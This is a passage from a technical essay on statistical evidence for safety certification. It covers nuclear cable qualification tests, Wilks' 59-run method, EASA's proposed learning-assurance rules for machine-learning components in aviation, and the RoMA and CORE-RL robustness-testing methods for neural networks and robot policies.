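Bustard's preferred explanation is that the insulation swelled until it split the cable's outer jacket, and that either the sudden release of pressure let the insulation crack or the jacket pulled pieces of it away. Single conductors removed from the same type of cable showed no large difference between the two procedures. He concluded that engineers shouldn't use tests of single conductors to qualify multiconductor cables, or assume that one rubber of this family will behave like another. His findings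 weaken the case for qualifying equipment by its similarity to something already tested.

Simultaneous exposure was not always worse. One of the other cables performed equally well in both tests, and another had much lower insulation resistance in the sequential test at the start of the simulated accident. The worst order also depends on the material. Fifield and colleagues describe experiments at 150°C in which a rubber insulation lost its stretch fastest when radiation came before heat, while a polyethylene insulation lost it fastest when heat came first.

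The dose rate also affects how much damage the radiation does. When radiation arrives quickly, oxygen may not have time to diffuse into the insulation, so the interior can escape damage that it would suffer over decades. In a hypothetical example by Fifield and colleagues, 50 megarads at a laboratory's dose rate does only as much damage as 8 megarads at a plant's, so the laboratory would need about 312 megarads to match 50 at the plant's rate. Fifield and colleagues know of no documented case of this effect in cables removed from service, and the generous standard dose may compensate for it.

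Some insulation materials deteriorate faster under radiation at 50 to 60°C than at higher temperatures, so raising the temperature during irradiation could make the test less severe. Radiation cuts the molecules that tie the plastic's crystals together, and this does less harm when heat lets the molecules move more freely. Under the international standard that the NRC endorsed in 2023, engineers should consider different sequences and aim for the worst deterioration expected in service, which requires knowing how the particular material behaves.

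### What three passes show

If engineers test three specimens and all three pass, the evidence is as weak as when three wings survive their tests. The 95% upper bound on the failure probability is $1-0.05^{1/3}$, or 63%, so the lower bound on reliability is 37%. Six passes raise the lower bound to 61%. Raychem tested six specimens, but with three different amounts of thermal ageing, so it did not repeat the same test six times.

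Larger programmes do find failures. Of 15 cables that Brookhaven aged to the equivalent of 40 years and put through a simulated accident, three had problems that could have affected their safety function. If the 15 had been a random sample from one population, the upper bound on the failure probability would be 44%. They included several designs, so that bound doesn't apply to any one design.

Engineers rely on severe test conditions to make up for the small samples, and this can work under the right assumptions. Suppose the temperature at which a cable fails is normally distributed across specimens with a known standard deviation. If three specimens survive at a temperature $m$ standard deviations above that of a real accident, the upper bound on the failure probability in the accident is $\Phi(0.336-m)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

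| Margin above the accident temperature | Upper bound on failure probability after three passes, 95% |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 1 standard deviation | 25% |
| 2 standard deviations | 4.8% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.4% |

A margin of 8°C gives a lot of assurance if cables differ by 3°C, and much less if they differ by 10°C. We can't tell from three passes how much they differ, because nobody has measured where the specimens would have failed. It is also doubtful that the failure points follow a normal distribution. Fifield and colleagues note that failures in accident tests usually start at localised defects, and can differ between cables that have aged in the same way. They say that following cables through their whole life to failure would take many replicates and could be expensive.

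They also point out that US plants have run for more than 55 years without systematic problems. That is good evidence about ordinary service, but very few of these cables have been exposed to steam from an accident.

Analysts can overlook the statistical weakness when they use the results. In *Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization Case Study*, Blanchard and Youngblood asked which equipment in one reactor most needed qualification. They sorted the vulnerable components inside containment into about 50 groups and found that qualifying 17 of these groups kept the calculated frequency of core damage within 10% of its original value. The calculation assumed that qualified equipment never fails because of the environment and that unqualified equipment always does. This assumption is reasonable for ranking components, but a test of three specimens can't justify a failure probability of zero.

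### Fifty-nine runs of a computer model

Engineers can run more trials when they simulate the same accidents on a computer. They calculate quantities such as the peak temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel, which US rules have long limited to 2,200°F (1,204°C). The inputs, such as the reactor's power and the rate of heat transfer, are uncertain, so engineers assign each a probability distribution, draw a new set of values for every run, and record the peak temperature. With 59 runs, they can use the highest result as a 95%/95% limit, meaning they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all possible runs would fall at or below it.

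The statistician Samuel Wilks published the theory behind this method in 1941. Let $T_{95}$ be the unknown temperature that 95% of runs would stay below. The highest of $n$ results is too low to serve as a limit only if every run falls below $T_{95}$. For independent runs, the probability of this is $0.95^n$, which must be at most 0.05. This is the zero-failure rule for a 5% failure rate, and it requires 59 runs, because the chance of a limit that is too low is 5.1% with 58 runs and 4.8% with 59. The method works for any continuous distribution of temperatures and any number of uncertain inputs.

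The limit tends to be cautious, since on average 98.3% of possible runs lie below the highest of 59. Engineers willing to do 93 runs can use the second-highest result instead. As with the camera scenes, a second attempt after a failed one raises the chance of a false pass, from 4.8% to 9.5% if $T_{95}$ is just above the regulatory limit.

Wilks' method doesn't account for error in the computer model. If the equations underestimate the peak temperature by 100°F in every run, adding a thousand runs to the original 59 won't correct the error. The limit is also wrong if engineers chose input distributions that are too narrow. They can compare the model with experiments and treat its uncertain coefficients as additional random inputs, but random sampling can't reveal a physical process that the model omits. Bustard's tests revealed such a process when swelling insulation split a cable's jacket,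 although he had too few specimens to estimate how often this would happen.

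## Aviation's proposed rules for machine-learning components

A cable fails in an accident because heat, radiation and steam have damaged it, but software doesn't deteriorate this way. If a flight-control program gives a wrong output in its tenth year of service, it would have given the same output on its first day from the same inputs and internal state. Engineers can't age software in an oven, but they can run it on many inputs and count the failures. However, no test of practical length can demonstrate aviation's strictest target of one failure in a billion hours, so authorities approve software mainly by checking how its developers specified, wrote and tested it.

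Most of those checks reveal little about a trained neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a different set, which it calls learning assurance.

### How long a test would take

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would have to be about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take about 114 years to appear on average, and one failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate. To show the rate with 95% confidence under the zero-failure rule, the 10,000 copies would have to run for about 340 years without a failure.

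A target of one failure in a billion hours is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. That implies the fleet flies roughly 100 million hours in total. Demonstrating the rate takes three billion hours, about 30 times as many.

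They also worked out what a tester should believe after a run without failures. Let $\lambda$ be the program's unknown failure rate, and suppose the tester starts out treating every value of $\lambda$ as equally plausible. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability that the program survives another $t$ hours is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\;t_0\,e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

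A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and a 9% chance of surviving the next 10,000. It must already have run for a billion hours without failing to have an even chance of lasting another billion. A tester with good reason for optimism can start from a more favourable assumption, but then most of the final confidence comes from that assumption and very little from the test.

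Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which testers removed bugs from six programs one at a time. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. They extrapolated the trend to the required rate, which is about three failures in a million billion inputs for a system that reads ten inputs a second. Testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

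Redundancy helps less with software than with hardware, even when separate teams write each version, because some inputs are hard for every team. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, and each of two programs fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent overall, both would fail on one input in a million, but here both fail on one in 10,000. Two neural networks given images of the same foggy scene may well have this problem.

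Computers have become much faster since 1993. A cluster running 10,000 copies of a simulation at 1,000 times real speed would complete three billion simulated hours in under two weeks. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that simulation has made much longer tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulated environment is realistic and whether the program that marks each output right or wrong can be trusted, since an error in either affects every run.

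### What developers show instead

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which both EASA and the FAA accept. Developers write down what the software must do, break this into more detailed requirements, and write code that they can trace back to the requirements. They derive tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have exercised and which parts. If no test has reached a piece of code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

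The amount of evidence required depends on the software's assurance level, which reflects how much harm a failure could do. At level C, tests must execute every statement in the code. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The next table lists these levels with the rates that authorities usually allow for failures of each severity on large aircraft. DO-178C doesn't assign failure rates to software.

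| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | One in a billion | 3 billion |
| B | Hazardous | One in 10 million | 30 million |
| C | Major | One in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| D | Minor | No comparable limit | – |

A good development process is only indirect evidence of a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini imagine a development method that has produced $n$ systems, all of which met their reliability target. For someone with no earlier opinion of the method, the expected chance that the next system will also meet its target is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is 92% after ten successes. Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody has confirmed all ten successes, when confirming each one would take billions of hours.

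In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini summarised DO-178B, the previous edition, as requiring a very low failure probability but, because nobody can prove it, allowing the software to be certified by another, insufficient method. Some engineers had cited their work to defend the standard, arguing that it is right not to demand a demonstration that nobody can give. Littlewood and Strigini disagree, and would prefer authorities to state how much confidence the evidence supports, and then either accept that risk openly, set a less strict requirement or keep the system out of service. Their objection seems logically right, although airliners with software approved this way have a very good safety record.

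### Why tracing and coverage fail for a network

Developers of a neural network can trace the code that runs it to requirements, but that code mostly multiplies and adds numbers. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.31 rather than 0.29. In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, the drafting committee describes the weights as a low-level design that a machine has developed and that people can't trace directly to the required function.

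Coverage is even less informative. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. Developers could reach full coverage with one photograph of a runway and still not know how the network handles any other.

### Learning assurance, step by step

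EASA set out its approach in a 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The levels describe how much authority the AI has. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with a person and may act under human oversight. The paper does not cover Level 3, which is advanced automation with little or no human intervention. The paper is guidance for early applicants, and EASA can apply the paper's objectives to individual projects through special conditions.

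In learning assurance, developers take planned steps to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component performs as required, handles new inputs and tolerates disturbances. Software development is usually drawn as a V, with design on the way down and verification on the way up. EASA adds a second V for data, training and checks on the trained model, which makes the diagram a W.

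One use case in the concept paper is a visual landing guidance system. A simplified, hypothetical version is enough to show the steps. In it, a network finds the runway in camera images during an approach.

Developers define one **operational domain** for the whole aircraft system and another for the learned component. For the runway network, the component's domain might include distance, approach angle, sun position, cloud, rain and types of runway marking. EASA gives little guidance on how to describe these domains. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* offers a tabular language for doing so. In a trial on a collision-avoidance system, the language produced a more detailed domain than earlier attempts had for the same application.

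Developers have to show that their data are complete, accurate, correctly labelled and representative of the domain. They need separate sets for training the network, choosing between versions and running the final test. For the runway network, this should mean keeping all images from one landing in the same set, because consecutive frames are nearly identical.

EASA also expects evidence that the domain contains no gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), one approach EASA suggests is to divide the domain into multidimensional boxes and check the amount of data and the model's stability in each. With four parameters and five ranges for each, the runway network's domain has 625 boxes. This check can find problems that an overall test misses. If the boxes are equally common and the network fails on every image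 in one box but nowhere else, its overall failure rate is 0.16%, and it has a 62% chance of getting through 299 random images without a failure.

The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of parameters, reaching almost 9.8 million with ten. To rule out a 5% failure rate in each box, the network must process 59 images per box without a failure, or 576 million images overall. Developers can merge boxes or leave out impossible combinations, but then they have to justify assuming that the network behaves similarly throughout each larger box.

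Developers train the network before deployment and then freeze it. If they use the training process as evidence of safety, they must also qualify the training software and hardware. EASA prefers evidence from tests of the finished model.

They then have to show that the network still works on the aircraft's computer. Suppose they trained the runway network with 32-bit numbers, but the onboard processor uses 8-bit ones. Rounding the weights could change some outputs, so they must show that the conversion hasn't made performance worse. If they later change the processor, they must analyze which evidence still applies.

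A network generalises if it performs about as well on new inputs as on its training data. Objective LM-04 in the concept paper calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on the error to expect on new data. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that developers typically combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis, such as measures of the model's complexity.

These two kinds of evidence differ greatly in how much data they need. If developers keep $n$ independent images out of training, then with probability $1-\delta$ the true error rate exceeds the error rate on those images by no more than

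$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For a gap of one percentage point at 95% confidence, they need about 15,000 images. If they want to use the training images themselves, they have to allow for the fact that training selected this network because it did well on them. The simplest correction counts all the networks that training could have produced. If there are $M$ of them, the gap is at most

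$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

A network with a million 8-bit weights has $M = 2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible versions, so $\ln M$ is about 5.5 million and the developers need 28 billion images. If the network made no errors in training, a sharper formula reduces this to about 555 million. More sophisticated theory can reduce it further, but a separate test set is usually the practical way to get a useful bound. Both formulas apply only if the images come from the same conditions as those in service, so neither covers a runway type missing from the data.

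Developers also test robustness, which is how well the network handles small changes, such as sensor noise, and adverse conditions. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), statistical testing alone can't satisfy EASA's objectives because no finite test set covers every possible input. Formal proof can sometimes cover the inputs that testing misses. Researchers used a solver called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system. Those networks take only five numbers as input. Proofs are generally harder for networks that process camera images, which can contain millions of numbers.

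EASA commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical methods for meeting these objectives. A consortium of Airbus Protect and two French partners, LNE and Numalis, studied data representativeness, generalisation guarantees and robustness. In announcing the final report, EASA (2024) says the consortium tried out methods and tools on complex aviation use cases and proposed a development pipeline based on the W-shaped process. The agency had already used early findings in the concept paper. EASA's announcement doesn't present any of the methods as a general guarantee, and it doesn't set a pass mark.

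**Monitoring in use.** The operator records data and watches for deteriorating performance or conditions outside the domain. For the runway network, engineers could compare its past outputs with the aircraft's recorded position. Monitoring can also supply statistical evidence that no test before approval could. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly about 3.5 million hours a year, and one year without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1.2 million hours. That bound is well within the usual limit for level C but about 900 times the limit for level A. This calculation assumes that the records reveal every failure.

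### What the November 2025 proposal adds

EASA turned this guidance into proposed specifications in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. Like the concept paper, the notice covers AI assistance (Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2). It sets out general requirements for all parts of aviation, partly to meet the EU's AI Act. As EASA describes it in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, organisations would have to define each system's operational domain, use representative and independent data sets, verify performance and robustness, and set measurable indicators for monitoring. Safety-related systems could not keep learning in service, so developers would retrain them offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change.

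EASA also proposes to limit how critical the first AI systems can be. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the head of its AI programme as saying that the agency will initially accept no learned components at level A or B. Authorities therefore don't yet have to decide what evidence would be enough to approve a network whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

The limit also makes statistical testing feasible. If a learned component at level C has to meet the usual rate of one failure in 100,000 hours by itself, developers need 300,000 hours of testing without a failure. That would take 34 years with one copy, about four months with 100 copies, and much less time in simulation. So the classic objection to testing, that it takes too long, mostly doesn't apply to the components EASA is prepared to consider. EASA could therefore ask for a statistical demonstration, although making the test conditions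 realistic would still be a problem.

### The FAA's preference for testing the finished model

The FAA has worked from individual applications instead of general rules. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, developed a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing a slower algorithm. Because the network only gives advice, it is a level D function. Collins described its operational design domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on a way to show compliance without exempting the network from the usual assurance requirements.

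The FAA is concerned that the draft industry standard, ED-324, focuses too much on the development process and too little on the deployed model. It has told companies that they will need to set requirements for a model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside its domain, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to changes in input, and the completeness of its data. They would then have to produce evidence that the deployed system meets each one. This is closer to how engineers qualify a composite or a cable, because the evidence comes from the item itself. A process-based approach has advantages too, since a careful review of the data may find a missing runway type before anyone thinks to test it.

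### Where the rules stood in late 2026

The consultation on NPA 2025-07 was due to close in February 2026, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. EASA (2026) still described the NPA as a proposal in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to connect the general requirements to existing aviation rules. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for the rulemaking, lists more than a dozen regulations to amend, covering areas from aircraft design to drones and air traffic control. The September paper's list of recent publications doesn't include a second notice, but it does include a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which EASA released in June. That issue adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI, and EASA accepted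 comments on it until 12 August.

ED-324, which SAE calls ARP6983, is also late. In August 2025, the drafting committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aiming to publish in June 2026. The committee's EUROCAE web page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) gives the same status, as of 2 October. The first edition will cover only models that developers train offline on labelled examples and then freeze, and only up to level C. Supporting information, worked use cases and a study of reinforcement learning are due by mid-2027.

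Neither EASA's accounts of NPA 2025-07 nor the committee's presentation of ED-324 mentions a common confidence level, such as the 99% and 95% used for aircraft composites. The concept paper's definition of learning assurance refers to "an adequate level of confidence", and LM-04 requires a bound but doesn't specify its size. Applicants propose performance requirements that suit the function, and the authority decides whether to accept them.

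A single maximum failure rate may not suit every component. A runway network that misses one image in 100 may be safe if the system combines 30 images a second and the misses are scattered, but dangerous if the misses all come in the last few seconds of an approach. But without a maximum, a weak result can still count as quantified. If the runway network passes a test of 29 independent images without a failure, its developers can state with 95% confidence that it fails on less than 10% of such images, and the authority has to judge whether that is good enough.

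## Neural networks tested under simulated noise and combined faults

EASA wants developers to put a bound on a network's errors, but it doesn't specify how to calculate one for degraded inputs, such as images from a noisy camera. Researchers have proposed two simulation methods for this. RoMA adds random noise to an image, measures how close the network comes to a confident mistake, and uses a normal distribution to estimate how often it would make one. CORE-RL adds noise to a robot's sensor readings and commands and counts the failures. RoMA needs far fewer samples when failures are rare, but only because it assumes a shape for the unsampled part of the distribution.

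### How RoMA estimates a failure rate from near misses

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, developed the method for image classifiers. A classifier gives every label a confidence score and chooses the label with the highest score. To find out how noise affects its answer for one image, the tester:

1. makes about 1,000 copies of the image and adds random noise to each, up to a fixed limit per pixel;
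2. runs the network on each copy and records the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label;
3. checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution and, if they don't, applies a transformation called Box–Cox that often makes them normal, then checks again;
4. uses the mean and standard deviation to calculate the probability that a score will exceed a chosen limit, such as 60%.

In one example with 10,000 noisy copies of an image, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The limit of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so under a normal distribution, about 4% of the copies would score above it. The image's robustness score is therefore about 96%.

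In this case the tester could have counted failures directly, since about 400 of the 10,000 copies should be over the limit. The normal distribution becomes useful when failures are too rare to show up in the sample. Aircraft engineers similarly record breaking stresses instead of passes and fails so that they can estimate rare failures from a fitted distribution. But an A-basis value estimates a point 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, while a failure rate of one in a billion corresponds to a point six standard deviations out.

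When Levy and Katz tested RoMA on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, fewer than 13% of the images gave normally distributed scores before the transformation. With the transformation, RoMA produced an answer for 90% of the images at one noise level, and for 82% of attempts when they varied the level. It failed more often when the noise was very weak or very strong. They suspect that weak noise leaves all the scores nearly the same, while strong noise spreads them almost evenly.

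RoMA returns no result for a tenth of the images, so an average robustness score can only include the rest. Across the ten categories, the average failure rate on those remaining images was about 1.6%. If the network failed half the time on the excluded images, the true average would be about 6%.

In most of Levy and Katz's tests, the noise changed each pixel by at most 0.04, or about 10 of 256 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Scratches on a camera lens, which they mention as a natural source of disturbance, can change some pixels much more than that. So can a patch of glare, and both change neighbouring pixels together.

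### From one image to a category of images

An extension called gRoMA averages the scores of many images in a category. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) applied it to 100 images from each CIFAR-10 category. The averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes.

To allow for the small sample, they used Hoeffding's inequality. If $n$ independent values all lie between $a$ and $b$, the probability that their average exceeds the true mean by more than $t$ is at most

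$$\exp\left(-\frac{2nt^2}{(b-a)^2}\right).$$

They set $t$ to five percentage points and reported that the chance of a larger error was below 0.16% for every category. This result depends heavily on their assumption that the robustness scores lie within five standard deviations of their mean, as nearly all values from a normal distribution do. A score can be anything from 0 to 100%, and with that range the formula gives a 61% chance for 100 images.

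The normality assumption doesn't suit scores that cluster near 100% with a few far below. In the original RoMA tests, on a different network, the airplane scores had a mean of 99.1% and a standard deviation of 5.2 points. A normal distribution with those values would put 43% of the scores above 100%. A calculation based on the full range of possible scores avoids this problem, and 600 images per category are enough for a five-point margin at 95% confidence. A narrower margin would need more images.

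The tool also skips any image that the network mislabels before noise is added. The network's test accuracy was 93.7%, so it mislabelled about one clean image in 16, and these errors don't lower its robustness score.

### The check against exact counting

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose using RoMA and gRoMA to regulate high-risk AI. An authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and describe the disturbances the system must tolerate. The developer would then use the tools to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, and would receive a certificate if the bound was within the limit. One advantage of the proposal is that someone other than the developer fixes the pass rule in advance. Another is that an independent laboratory can repeat the test without seeing the network's weights.

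Levy and Perl cite a comparison with the Exact Count algorithm as evidence of RoMA's accuracy. Exact Count divides the input space into ever smaller regions until each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the unsafe volume. Levy and Perl write that RoMA came within 1% of the exact answer on networks small enough for this method, such as the 300-neuron networks of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for which researchers have proved some safety properties.

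The original results don't support that example. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) ran Exact Count on five ACAS Xu networks, and it reached its 24-hour limit on all of them. RoMA took at most 16 minutes per network and gave failure rates between 0.8% and 2.8%, but there were no exact results to check these against. RoMA's agreement with Exact Count comes from six small artificial networks.

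| Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate |
|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% |
| 20.88% | 20.76% |
| 50.33% | 50.48% |
| 55.44% | 54.44% |
| 68.20% | 67.94% |
| 95.35% | 95.41% |

RoMA's estimates were all close, though four of the six were too low. All of these networks fail so often that simply counting failures would have worked just as well. An error of one percentage point is tolerable when the failure rate is 50%, but it is ten million times as large as a limit of one in a billion.

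The same researchers tried RoMA on two versions of a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 75% to 82% of the sentences. When they introduced typing errors, the scores weren't normally distributed even after the transformation. However, they could test every possible single-letter error. For one version, the exact robustness was 94.6%, and the estimate from a sample was 94.4%. Levy and Perl find this encouraging, but it doesn't show that a normal curve can predict failures too rare to appear in the sample, because a random sample estimates an ordinary average well whatever the shape of the distribution.

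When the scores aren't normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest either testing every input, which is rarely possible, or narrowing the set of disturbances until the scores become normal. For example, a developer could test similar words instead of typing errors. The resulting certificate would be valid, but it wouldn't cover the typing errors that users might make. Repeatedly changing the disturbances until the data pass a normality test also makes it more likely that they pass by chance.

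### What a threshold of one in a billion requires

Levy and Perl say that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples are needed to certify a failure rate of one in a billion with 99% confidence. This is true, but they don't give the number. Setting the margin $t$ to $10^{-9}$ and the range to 1 gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 100}{2\,(10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3\times 10^{18}.$$

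A computer cluster that processed a million images a second would need about 73,000 years to complete the test. Even then, the network would pass only if its estimated failure rate was essentially zero, because the margin alone equals the maximum allowed failure rate.

The zero-failure rule needs about 4.6 billion images for the same claim, which would take the same cluster 77 minutes. Hoeffding's inequality needs far more because it uses only the range of the data, so it has to allow for outcomes that vary as much as coin tosses, even though outcomes that are almost always successes vary very little. The required sample grows with $1/t^2$ under Hoeffding's inequality and with $1/p$ under the zero-failure rule. In practice, no model could pass the Hoeffding test at this threshold. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding bounds are conservative and might lead developers to abandon safe models.

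A developer with a few thousand samples would therefore have to assume the shape of the tail. The highest score in a sample of 1,000 is usually a little over three standard deviations above the mean, so the normality test can't check the tail between there and six. If the scores actually followed a slightly heavier-tailed distribution, Student's $t$ with 30 degrees of freedom, a sample of 1,000 would often still pass the test. But about 390 scores in a billion would lie more than six standard deviations above the mean, compared with one in a billion for a normal distribution. Researchers who estimate rare outputs of language models also have to extrapolate beyond their data.

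A test can also miss failures that occur only on unusual images. Suppose one pedestrian in a million wears clothing that makes the network fail under almost any noise. The overall failure rate is then at least about one in a million, but a test on 10,000 images has only a 1% chance of including such a pedestrian. No analysis of the other images would reveal the problem.

### The emergency-braking study

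Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with a camera network for automatic emergency braking. They set a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours and divide it among three conditions: glare, a scratched lens and thermal noise in the sensor. They weight the failure probability in each condition by how often the condition occurs, and require that

$$\sum_i \omega_i\,P(\text{failure}\mid\text{condition } i) \le 10^{-9}.$$

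The study then describes how a developer would test pedestrian detection with gRoMA. It doesn't report a sample size, a normality result or a measured failure rate, and it leaves testing a real system to future work. It therefore can't show that scores from a braking camera are normally distributed, or that any network could pass.

Calculating the sum would also require converting from images to hours, because RoMA estimates a probability per noisy image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. As with the runway network, isolated errors matter less than several in a row, so the developer also needs a model of how errors in successive images are related.

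The sum also leaves out combinations. Thermal noise is always present, and a car with a scratched lens will sometimes drive into low sun.

### How CORE-RL tests control policies

GS and colleagues applied disturbances together and counted the failures. They tested policies for three simulated robots: a four-legged walker, a simple robot that moves to a goal, and a car that does the same. For each robot, they trained one policy with each of four algorithms, two of which penalise unsafe behaviour during training. They froze the 12 policies and treated them as black boxes, as a company would have to treat a policy bought from a supplier.

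An episode counts as a failure if the robot doesn't complete its task or if it exceeds a safety budget. Counting both keeps a policy that does very little from looking safe. One walker policy exceeded the safety budget in 98% of undisturbed episodes. With sensor noise, it never exceeded the budget but failed at its task in 86% of episodes.

Without noise, only two of the 12 policies met the 5% limit on the failure rate. The next table gives the observed failure rates of the best policy for each robot, all three trained with the same safety-penalising algorithm. The noise is random, and its strength is a fraction of each signal's range. To pass, a policy must have an exact binomial upper bound on its failure rate of at most 5%, with 90% confidence that all nine bounds for that policy hold simultaneously.

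| Noise | Walker | Goal-seeking robot | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% (pass) | 2.9% (pass) | 4.6% |
| Commands, 0.05 | 13.1% | 3.1% (pass) | 4.4% (pass) |
| Commands, 0.10 | 36.0% | 3.0% (pass) | 4.4% (pass) |
| Sensors, 0.05 | 92.0% | 38.9% | 74.1% |
| Sensors, 0.10 | 92.0% | 67.4% | 83.4% |
| Both, 0.10 | 92.5% | 68.2% | 84.2% |

The walker has the lowest failure rate in ideal conditions and the highest with noisy sensors. Its failure rate rises from under 1% to 92% between two neighbouring test settings, and the test can't show where between them the rise occurs. The certified domain is therefore a set of tested points, and a policy that passes at two of them may be unsafe between them.

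The car passes with noisy commands but fails without noise, probably because its true failure rate is close to the limit. With 10,000 episodes, a policy that fails 4.5% of the time has about an even chance of passing.

For some disturbances, the most extreme setting wasn't the worst. Delaying one car policy's commands by five time steps lowered its failure rate from 19.5% to 12.4%. Rearranging the car's surroundings raised that policy's failure rate to 91% for changes labelled mild and 68% for changes labelled hard.

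GS and colleagues also ran what they call an adversarial test, in which a bounded disturbance acts on the policy at every step. Sensor disturbances of up to 0.06 made the walker fail in only 3.1% of episodes, far less often than uniform random noise of up to 0.05 did. An attacker who could choose any disturbance up to 0.06 should be able to do at least as much damage as that noise, so either the two tests measure strength on different scales or the attack was weak. Passing the adversarial test therefore doesn't bound the damage a capable attacker could do.

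The definition of failure also has a large effect. The safety-penalising algorithms trained the policies to keep their safety cost below 25, but the main tests allowed a cost of up to 100. In the adversarial test of the walker, the average upper bound across the nine settings was 3.2% with a cost limit of 100, 38% with a limit of 50 and 80% with a limit of 25.

Along with the binomial bounds, CORE-RL uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the average reward, a score for how well the robot does its task. The best goal-seeking policy had an average reward of 21.7 over 10,000 episodes, but the lower bound was only −278. The 300-point margin implies that the researchers allowed for rewards spanning a range of 20,000. The bound is valid but so loose that it is almost useless to a buyer.

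### Testing every combination of faults

CORE-RL mostly combined two disturbances at a time. A robot in service might face more at once, and testing them separately can miss harmful interactions, such as those between heat, radiation and steam in a reactor cable. Suppose a robot can face five faults: sensor noise, a delay, a weak motor, a slippery floor and a heavy load. Each can be absent, moderate or severe, which gives $3^5 = 243$ combinations. The buyer wants a failure rate below 1% in every combination, with 95% confidence.

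If the robot must pass in all 243 combinations, each needs 299 runs without a failure, or 72,657 runs in total. This doesn't need a correction for the number of tests, because a robot that fails at least 1% of the time in some combination has at most a 5% chance of passing that combination's test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all 243.

A supplier may instead want to certify whichever combinations the robot passes and exclude the rest from its operational design domain. Now there are 243 chances to certify a bad combination by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% risk by 243, which raises the requirement to

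$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05/243)}{\ln(0.99)} = 844.6,$$

or 845 runs for each combination and 205,335 in total.

Both plans can easily reject good components. A robot that fails once in 100,000 runs in every combination has a failure rate 1,000 times lower than the limit, but it has only a 48% chance of completing 72,657 runs without a failure. The buyer can avoid this by deciding in advance to allow one failure per combination and increasing the number of runs to 473 for each.

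| Plan | Runs per combination | Total runs | Chance that the good robot passes in all 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must pass, no failures allowed | 299 | 72,657 | 48% |
| All must pass, one failure allowed in each | 473 | 114,939 | 99.7% |
| Certify those that pass, no failures allowed | 845 | 205,335 | 13% |

The last row is less discouraging than it looks because the good robot would still pass in an average of about 241 of the 243 combinations.

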